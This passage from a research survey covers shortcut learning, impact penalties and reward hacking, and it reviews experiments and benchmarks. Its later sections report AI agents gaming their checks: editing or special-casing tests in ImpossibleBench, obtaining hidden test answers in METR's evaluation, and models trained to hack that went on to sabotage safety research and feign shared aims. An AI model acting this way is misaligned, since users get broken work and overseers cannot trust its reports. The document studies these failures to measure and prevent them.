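How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is too restrictive because it rejects every proxy that is not the true reward up to scaling, and calls for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from bad ones. Its description of what the definition rejects is roughly right for the set of all policies, but wrong for finite lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues concede part of the objection. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high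 true value, most of which training is unlikely to find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. If a proxy is hackable, optimising it could make things worse, but the definition does not specify how probable that is.

### Penalising impact

Since no one can list everything worth protecting, several researchers have proposed penalising change in general. At each step the agent receives

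task reward − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from a shorter path through a vase, but not the large reward for an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs.

Simple measures of difference work poorly. As Amodei and colleagues point out, a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designers describe the state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options instead. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a discount factor for every step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative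 reachability is then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. The formula averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. The "max" means that only losses count. Suppose that half of all possible states of a room contain an intact vase and that, for simplicity, distance does not matter. After the vase breaks, the agent can reach none of that half, so the penalty is ½. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so they gave the same maximum penalty for one broken vase and for a hundred.

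Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which may be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a now and then did its best. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the corrected reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

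The top sum adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each extra goal. Dividing by the bottom sum puts the result on a common scale. For example, suppose that after doing nothing the agent could attain 10 on a goal involving the vase and 8 on a goal involving the window, while after walking through the vase it could attain 0 and 9. The changes add up to 11 and the bottom sum is 18, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.41. If it could attain 10 and 8.5 after walking around the vase, it would lose only 0.02.

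The penalty uses the absolute value of changes in the agent's abilities, so it penalises gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent about to be switched off could keep all its abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

The penalty's weight, λ, is hard to set well. If reaching the goal ends the task and makes every extra goal unattainable, the penalty for reaching it equals λ. An agent that earns 1 for the goal will therefore never finish if λ is above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which requires a way to recognise them when they occur.

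### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline has caused the most trouble. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the agent is also penalised for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

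The proposed fix is to compare the world with what it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalised for it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of interference formally. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the correction for side effects remains. If any policy then scores better than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has a reason to interfere. The paper proves that a version of its method with such a default removes this reason in environments without randomness.

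The inaction baseline, however, can lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

Turner and colleagues responded with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for the rescue once and gains nothing by reversing it. To catch delayed damage, such as when a vase is still falling, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent took each option and then did nothing.

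But it is sometimes desirable for an agent to undo its effects. In the 2020 paper, an agent opens the door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts it. After that, the broken vase counts as the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to shut the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to a baseline that runs from the start. To stop an agent from undoing its task, they also suggested rewarding every state in which the task is complete.

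In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found this unsatisfactory because some tasks have no completed state, a large reward for completion can outweigh the harm that follows it, and an agent that keeps earning this reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They concluded that no baseline yet allowed useful undoing while preventing the unwanted kind.

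Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, and measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty. The 2018 paper suggests a better default, such as following the road, but notes that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy. The 2020 paper rejects that aim because the baseline is meant to separate what the agent causes from what would happen anyway. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it gives little protection to a passenger whose safety depends on the agent continuing to act.

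Even with a good baseline, the penalties measure the agent's options, which are only a proxy for what people value. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, and attainable utility preservation penalises helpful changes as well as harmful ones. The corrected reward is also a proxy, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it. Both penalties avoided some side effects in small simulated worlds, but those results are far from showing that they would protect bystanders in a real street.

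### Pricing the harm

Economists usually propose a more direct remedy for a negative externality, charging for it. If the household with the wood stove pays a tax equal to the damage its smoke does, it has to take the harm to its neighbours into account. The same remedy works in the budget example. Suppose the planning software maximises √s + 0.071c, where 0.071 is roughly what one more unit of safety is worth at the best split. It then chooses about 50 for each and reaches a true value of 14.14, compared with 13.84 when safety is frozen at 30.

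To set that price, someone must already know that safety is at stake, be able to measure it and estimate its worth. The company can price safety only because the example names it. Similarly, the designer in Amodei and colleagues' example can set a price on breaking the vase by adding a penalty, but that penalty doesn't protect the socket or the walls. An impact penalty covers harms that nobody has named, but it also treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. Amodei and colleagues regard side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, and note that there's no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

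### The same omission in a predictor

A predictor's objective can leave out harm in a similar way, even though the predictor doesn't trade safety for speed. The logistic loss from the previous section depends only on the margin, which measures how confidently the model is right or wrong. Suppose a car's software sorts objects on the road into people and everything else, and it misclassifies an object with a margin of −2. The loss is ln(1 + e²), or about 2.13, whether the software mistakes a plastic bag for a person and the car brakes for no reason, or it mistakes a person for a plastic bag and the car may hit them.

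Accuracy has the same defect because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose that, on 1,000 images, one model makes ten mistakes, all false alarms, and another makes nine, five of which are missed pedestrians. The second model is more accurate, at 99.1% against 99.0%. Choosing it raises the proxy and lowers the true value, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair.

If a shortcut fails on 1% of examples, an unweighted average gives those examples only 1% of the weight, even if every one shows a person in the road. Engineers can give missed pedestrians more weight in the loss, but someone must first identify the harm and decide how much it should count. Weighting by label also treats all missed pedestrians alike, whether the car is parking or travelling at full speed, unless the data record the difference.

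## Experiments that plant a false cue in the training data

An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal a shortcut that rarely fails, so researchers use Pfungst's method and control the cue themselves. They build training data in which a known cue accompanies the right answer, train a model, and test it on examples where the cue is missing or points to a wrong answer. If accuracy drops when only the cue has changed, the model was relying on it.

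Without control over the cue, evidence that a model relies on it is indirect, because a drop in accuracy at a new site, for example, can have many causes. Some experiments leave the training data unchanged and make the cue conflict with the intended feature only in the test. These experiments also show which feature a model follows, as long as the test pictures or sentences differ from ordinary ones only in the cue.

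### Four early experiments

*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they went by shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50 did so only 22% of the time. The researchers then trained a new copy of ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. This copy went by shape 81% of the time. The network could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs had not made this necessary. The test has no worst-group accuracy, because a cat with an elephant's skin has no single correct label.

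Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard benchmark for planted cues in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each kind had the matching background, leaving only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 pictures. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group. Gourabathina and colleagues reran ordinary training on the same benchmark and got 84.1% on average and 69.1% on the worst group. The size of the gap depends on how researchers tune the training and how they weight the groups in the average.

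A third experiment tested models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first. In the standard training data, the second sentence usually follows if all its words also appear in the first. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS, in which all the second sentence's words appear in the first, but it follows only half the time. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" contains every word of "The lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't imply it. BERT scored 84% on the standard test. On HANS, it was right more than 90% of the time when the second sentence followed, and less than 20% of the time when it didn't.

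*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) repeated the test. BERT scored about 52% on HANS overall, where guessing scores 50%. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, scored 74.5%. Better general training evidently weakened this shortcut without removing it.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied what determines which of two usable features a model relies on. They generated artificial data in which they could separately vary a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. They then measured how much more a model relied on the more available feature than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little excess reliance, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce it. The networks favored availability at some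 loss of predictivity, which is consistent with the theory of simplicity bias. Making a cue more available in realistic images also increased the bias toward it.

### Planted cues in sound recordings

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted cues by choosing which recordings to include. They paired each of five target sounds with a sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one network on target clips that all contained the second sound and another on target clips that all lacked it. Each data set had five classes of 500 clips. They scored the networks by averaging accuracy on the target with accuracy on everything else, so guessing earns 0.5.

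| Target and cue | Trained with cue, tested with cue | Trained with cue, tested without | Trained without cue, tested with cue | Trained without cue, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

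Four of the five networks trained with the cue did significantly worse without it, and Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these four had learned the shortcut, while the network for dogs had not. The clearest case is the network meant to detect liquid, which did only slightly better than guessing without the women's voices.

The evidence that the bird network relied on wind is weaker than it looks, because the clips with and without a cue are different recordings, and some may be easier. The bird network trained without wind also scored 0.08 higher on the windy clips, so nearly half of the other bird network's drop of 0.18 might come from the choice of recordings. The applause network trained without laughter found the clips with laughter harder, so the other applause network's drop of 0.08 probably understates how much it relied on laughter.

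The study's main purpose was to test whether an auditor could discover such cues without knowing them in advance. Its detection pipeline blanks out parts of a clip to find which moments most affect the classifier's output, and keeps the top tenth. Six audio-language models then describe what remains, and a text model looks for sounds that recur across 30 clips. The pipeline reports a sound only if at least three of the six models describe it.

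The report clearly identified the cue for three of the four learned shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking). For wind, it gave only "continuous sound", so an auditor would have to listen to the clips to trace the cue. It did not falsely report a shortcut for clocks. The result is encouraging, but it covers only five pairs, and the cues were distinct sounds that occur at particular moments. A faint hum throughout every recording would be harder to isolate by blanking out parts of the audio.

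### Testing cues that are already in the text

Researchers can also do the reverse and remove a cue that the data already contain, as UNMASK does for text. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might be that the second sentence contains "never". Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.

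The pipeline then checks whether the classifier overpredicts that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. For the patterns that pass, a language model makes small edits that remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. A second language model checks the meaning, and the program checks that the pattern is gone. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the pipeline counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses.

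On the sentence-reasoning data, UNMASK selected ten patterns, and the editing test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, so an auditor who looked only at the data would have ranked it among the most worrying, but neither model measurably relied on it.

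On two collections of film reviews, the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could examine. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a sentiment classifier should detect words that express praise. Their explanation is reasonable, but they ran this check on only one model and one random seed.

Editing patterns out of a text gives less control than planting a false cue. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. When a text contains several patterns, the edits remove them together, so the measured effect may overstate how much any one pattern contributes.

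### Reweighting the groups

Once researchers know the cue, they can sort the training examples into groups by label and cue. The bird benchmark has four: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of it. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of the worst group,

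min over models of (max over groups g of L_g),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. They called the method group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight w_g and repeats two steps:

- multiply each w_g by exp(η·L_g), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1
- adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss Σ w_g L_g.

η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, three have a loss of 0.1, and waterbirds on land have a loss of 2. With η = 1, which is far larger than researchers use, the weight of waterbirds on land rises to 0.69 in one round. A version for small groups also adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, because small groups usually do worse on new examples than in training. Here n_g is the group's size and C is a setting.

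Reweighting fails if the network memorises the exceptions, because their training loss then falls to almost zero and no group has a clearly higher loss than the others. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined reweighting with either early stopping or strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes memorising harder. On the bird images, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% with ordinary settings and to 84.6% with strong weight decay, while average accuracy remained close to 97%. The method requires a group label for every training and validation example, so someone must first identify the cue and record where it occurs.

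### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned to detect birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) therefore proposed last-layer retraining in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A network's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and its last layer adds these up with weights to give the answer. Engineers freeze the earlier layers and refit only the last one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. The background no longer predicts the bird in this set, so the new weights have to favour other features.

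Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set takes minutes and needs group labels only for that set. The set should contain examples the network has not trained on, because if the network already classifies them perfectly, there is almost no loss to learn from. Retraining the last layer can't create a feature that the earlier layers failed to learn.

Ravuru and Srivastava used their automatically discovered patterns in place of human group labels. On online comments, where mentions of a demographic group are correlated with the label "toxic", retraining only BERT's last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published figure of 70.1% using human labels. The same method didn't help on sentence reasoning, perhaps because the earlier layers had not kept grammar and word overlap separate.

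Some methods try to do without group labels by using the model's errors to find the neglected groups. Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, gives more weight to examples where the model assigns a low probability to the correct label. It then adjusts the last layer only along the few feature directions in which those examples vary most. On the bird images, it reached 90.1% worst-group accuracy without information about the backgrounds. But errors can also come from noisy labels or hard cases. In the same comparison, an older method that infers groups from errors lowered worst-group accuracy on a registry of heart patients from 93.3% to 52.7%.

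### Penalising explanations that point at the cue

Explanation methods estimate which parts of an input influenced a model's output, often shown as a heat map over an image. If the heat map highlights a watermark instead of a face, engineers can add a penalty to the training loss for using the watermark. The simplest version penalises any influence from regions a person has marked as irrelevant. This version doesn't work for a cue such as a colour cast, which covers the same pixels as the intended feature.

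A newer version looks for the cue inside the network. Let a be the list of activations at some layer, meaning the numbers that the layer passes on, and let q be 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is not. Using examples from a single class, engineers estimate the direction in which the activations change when the cue appears:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q).

They then continue training with the loss

L = L_class + λ(∇ₐf · v)²,

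where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and f is the network's output. The term ∇ₐf · v measures how fast the output changes as the activations move along v. If it is 3, the penalty is 9λ, and training can lower it by making the output less sensitive to the cue. The engineers need cue labels for a representative set of examples. If they estimate v badly, the penalty can suppress an intended feature instead.

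### Comparing the corrections when data are scarce

Most tests of these methods include hundreds of examples from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, wanted conditions closer to those in medicine, where data are scarce. Most of their tests used 800 training and 200 validation images, with a cue that matched the label 98% of the time, so each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The network was ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

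In the simplest task, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the false cue. It scored 97.5% on validation images and 51.1% on test images in which all four groups were the same size. On tissue images from two hospitals that stain their samples in different colours, the scores were 99.0% and 55.3%. The validation scores alone would not have revealed the problem in either task.

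Delzer and Bender compared the three kinds of correction with a counterfactual method. The method makes small changes to a picture that flip the network's answer, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, for instance, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This enlarges the rare groups without anyone labelling the cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the other methods received correct group labels.

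| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Groups reweighted | Explanation penalty | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smile, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital colour | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
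| The same, with only one rare group | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

No method worked in every test. The counterfactual method had the highest average across groups in six of the study's nine tests, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on one version of the tissue data, and Delzer and Bender could not determine why. Last-layer retraining helped little on the squares, where the network already classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly. It did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group.

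The ranking deserves some caution. Bender helped develop the counterfactual method, and a network trained on balanced data served as the expert, which gave the method information that the biased training images did not contain. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, which its inventors advise against, and Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut instead of training with it from the start. These choices gave every method the same starting network, but they probably made the established methods look worse than they would under their usual conditions.

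In practice, engineers also seldom have correct group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with a tool that sorts heat maps into clusters that should each correspond to one decision rule. The tool worked well for background brightness but produced nothing usable for gender, and only 20% of its labels were right in one rare group of the watermark images. With the tool's labels, the explanation penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 45.8% on the follicles, lower than the uncorrected network's 48.1%.

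The settings were also hard to choose. With two validation images in a rare group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If engineers try hundreds of settings, some will score 100% by luck. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores were consistently higher than test scores, and that for the more complex cues they sometimes led to the wrong settings.

Consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers across samples or wordings, does not reliably remove a shortcut, because a model can apply a shortcut as consistently as the intended rule. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained language models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" went along with certain ratings, then reversed the link in the test. Consistency training reduced the resulting failure in half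 of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance.

### How common are shortcuts in ordinary data?

Experiments with planted cues can't show how common shortcut learning is in practice, because the experimenter decides how strong the cue is and how often it fails. The audio study's result, four learned shortcuts out of five, applies only to the five pairs of sounds chosen for it. A cue that is right 98% of the time may be rare in real data, or typical of data from a few hospitals. Africa and Mani likewise leave open whether models with deliberately induced failures represent deployed ones well. Most of these experiments also plant one cue at a time, whereas real datasets can contain many that reinforce or cancel one another.

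The experiments also turned up cues that nobody had planted. A black bar covered part of a few tissue images from one hospital, and in Delzer and Bender's sample it appeared only on images of healthy tissue. The supposedly clean applause clips often contained crowd noise, which the audio pipeline flagged as a cue the classifier used. This suggests that accidental cues arise easily, but the researchers did not remove either cue to measure how much the model depended on it.

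The follicle data set is closer to an ordinary case because Delzer and Bender did not alter it. The intended feature is the number of cell layers around the follicle. The cue is the follicle's size, since about four-fifths of the follicles at each stage have the size typical of that stage. The uncorrected network scored 89.3% on validation images and 48.1% on its worst test group. But Delzer and Bender included this data set because they already knew about the cue, so it doesn't show how often such cues occur.

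UNMASK searches data with no planted cue, but it can find only patterns that a short program can express, which excludes tone, topic and most of what matters in a picture. The sentence-reasoning data were also already well known to contain shortcuts. To estimate how common shortcuts are, researchers would have to choose systems regardless of whether anyone suspected a cue, and test each one by changing the candidate cues. None of these experiments chose systems this way.

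## Experiments with agents that exploit their task

The models in the planted-cue experiments only gave answers. An agent also acts, so a misleading cue can change what it does along the way even if its final answer is right. An agent may also be able to raise its score by interfering with the process that scores it. For example, an agent that writes software can often edit the tests that check its work.

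### Early cases

The best-known example comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

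Similar exploits are older than neural-network agents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by keeping the highest-scoring ones and varying them at random. In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on reaching a target and expected them to learn to walk. Some instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and reached it by falling over. In another case, a program for braking aircraft applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero, and earned a perfect score. Researchers contributed their most surprising stories, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such exploits happen.

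In those cases the score was faulty, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their version of the video game CoinRun, the agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it used that skill to go right instead of to get the coin. As in the earlier example of the stars and moons, position served as the shortcut. The agent made this mistake less often when some training levels had the coin in a random place.

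### Measuring the damage

To measure side effects, researchers need a second score that the agent never receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a set of small simulated worlds with such a hidden score. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route involves pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, but a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while the hidden score also subtracts points for a trapped box. Two standard learning algorithms learned to take the shortest route and trap the box.

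Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation, their penalty on changes in what an agent could achieve, in five small worlds of this kind. With the full version of the penalty, the agent avoided the damage in all five. But each world contains only a handful of objects, and the researchers designed each around a single known side effect.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test, *SafeLife*, from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. One misplaced cell can set off changes that spread and destroy a distant pattern. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. The benchmark measures damage by comparing the final positions of each type of cell with the positions they would have had if the agent had done nothing. It averages these positions over time because some patterns keep moving on their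 own. Agents trained only on the points did their task well but caused large side effects.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) added their penalty to SafeLife agents, using a single randomly generated extra goal. The agents then avoided many of the side effects, though they still did some damage and performed modestly worse at the task. This is better evidence for impact penalties than the small gridworlds provide. However, researchers can rerun SafeLife without the agent to see what it changed, which they can't do with a street or a hospital.

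### A planted cue for a web search

Agents built on language models act by writing text, and another program carries out some of that text as commands. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a cue for one such command. They trained a small open model on 500 factual questions, where a web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where running code is useful. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

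In each training run, they added one cue to every factual question. The cue was a made-up web-index number, a label reading "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these affects whether a search would help. They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue and measured how often it searched the web.

| Cue in training | Advanced maths, cue present | Advanced maths, cue absent | School maths, cue present | School maths, cue absent |
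|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index number | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" label | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

Agents trained on the same questions without a cue searched at most 3.9% of the time in these tests, so the cue's wording alone does not explain the increase.

With the web-index number, the agent got 83.0% of the school problems right when the cue was present and 84.4% when it was absent, so anyone who checked only the answers would have seen almost nothing wrong. The extra searches are a side effect that does little harm, but the reward would not penalize a more harmful command either, as long as the final answer stayed correct.

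The effect depended on how strongly training linked the answer-tag instruction to factual questions. If at least 80% of the training questions with the instruction were factual, the agent's search rate on advanced maths rose by 12 to 22 percentage points when the instruction was present. If 70% or fewer were factual, the rise was about 2 points or less.

Yang and colleagues also planted cues for the other tool by adding text typical of programming, such as the header of a code notebook, to the maths problems in training. When factual questions contained this text, the agents used code hardly more than agents trained without the cues. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. They base this on accuracy during training, which rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths.

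A reversal test then swapped the cues. Programming text on the factual questions raised the agent's search rate on maths by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search and the cue was perfectly reliable. Search-related labels on the maths problems barely increased its use of code. The cue's meaning therefore had to suit the tool, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour cues that are easy to extract.

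The evidence that skill matters is weaker. Web search was always the well-learned tool and code the poorly learned one, so some other difference between the two tools could explain the result. Each condition also had only one training run, of 30 steps, on one small model. Training the agent to use code well and then giving it a programming cue would help distinguish between the explanations.

### Coding tasks that no one can pass honestly

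An unneeded search does not raise the agent's score. To measure how often agents cheat for a higher score, researchers must distinguish real solutions from exploits, which usually means reading long transcripts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks that agents cannot complete honestly.

The experiment used two standard sets of programming tasks, in which each task has a written description and tests that check the code. The tests were changed to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. Agents are instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is faulty. An agent can pass only by violating those instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

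The benchmark has 103 short algorithm problems and 349 repairs to real software with many files. A language model wrote the changed tests. For the software repairs, Zhong and colleagues ran the changed tests on both the known correct repair and the unrepaired software, and discarded any task where either one passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. Some models mostly rewrote the tests, while others more often left the tests alone and wrote code that detected the case being tested and returned whatever result would pass. More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models from Anthropic cheated less than an older one. Agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which suggests that they did not cheat only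 when a problem was beyond them.

Passing the tests proves that the code violates the description, but not that the model was trying to deceive anyone. In one case, the model defended its code by saying it kept the software compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task. Whether it meant to deceive matters when assigning blame, but either way the user gets software that passes its tests and does the wrong thing.

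The models in that study are now more than a year old. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on the documentation for Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview, lists hack rates for that model of 37.5% and 20.0% on impossible coding problems under two conditions, the lowest of the models compared. These figures are second-hand and come from different tasks, so they can't be compared with the ImpossibleBench rates, but they suggest that the behaviour had not disappeared.

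### When cheating changes the measurement

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem with tasks that could be solved honestly. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026).

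In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of working out a solution.

The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

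- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual practice, it is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

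Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much of the assigned work a user would receive, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that took an exploit might have solved the task without one. Counting it as success credits the model with problems it never solved. Discarding the attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval becomes so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

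OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

An agent that cheats on coding tests throughout its training might learn only a few tricks for those tests, or it might learn something more general, such as doing whatever earns a high score or ignoring what its developers want.

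In late 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied this question in coding environments like those the company uses to train its products. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the environments also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

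Researchers outside Anthropic don't have its models or training environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and three known exploits. In one version, the instructions described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the exploits and then trained without any hints, and two of the four learned to hack.

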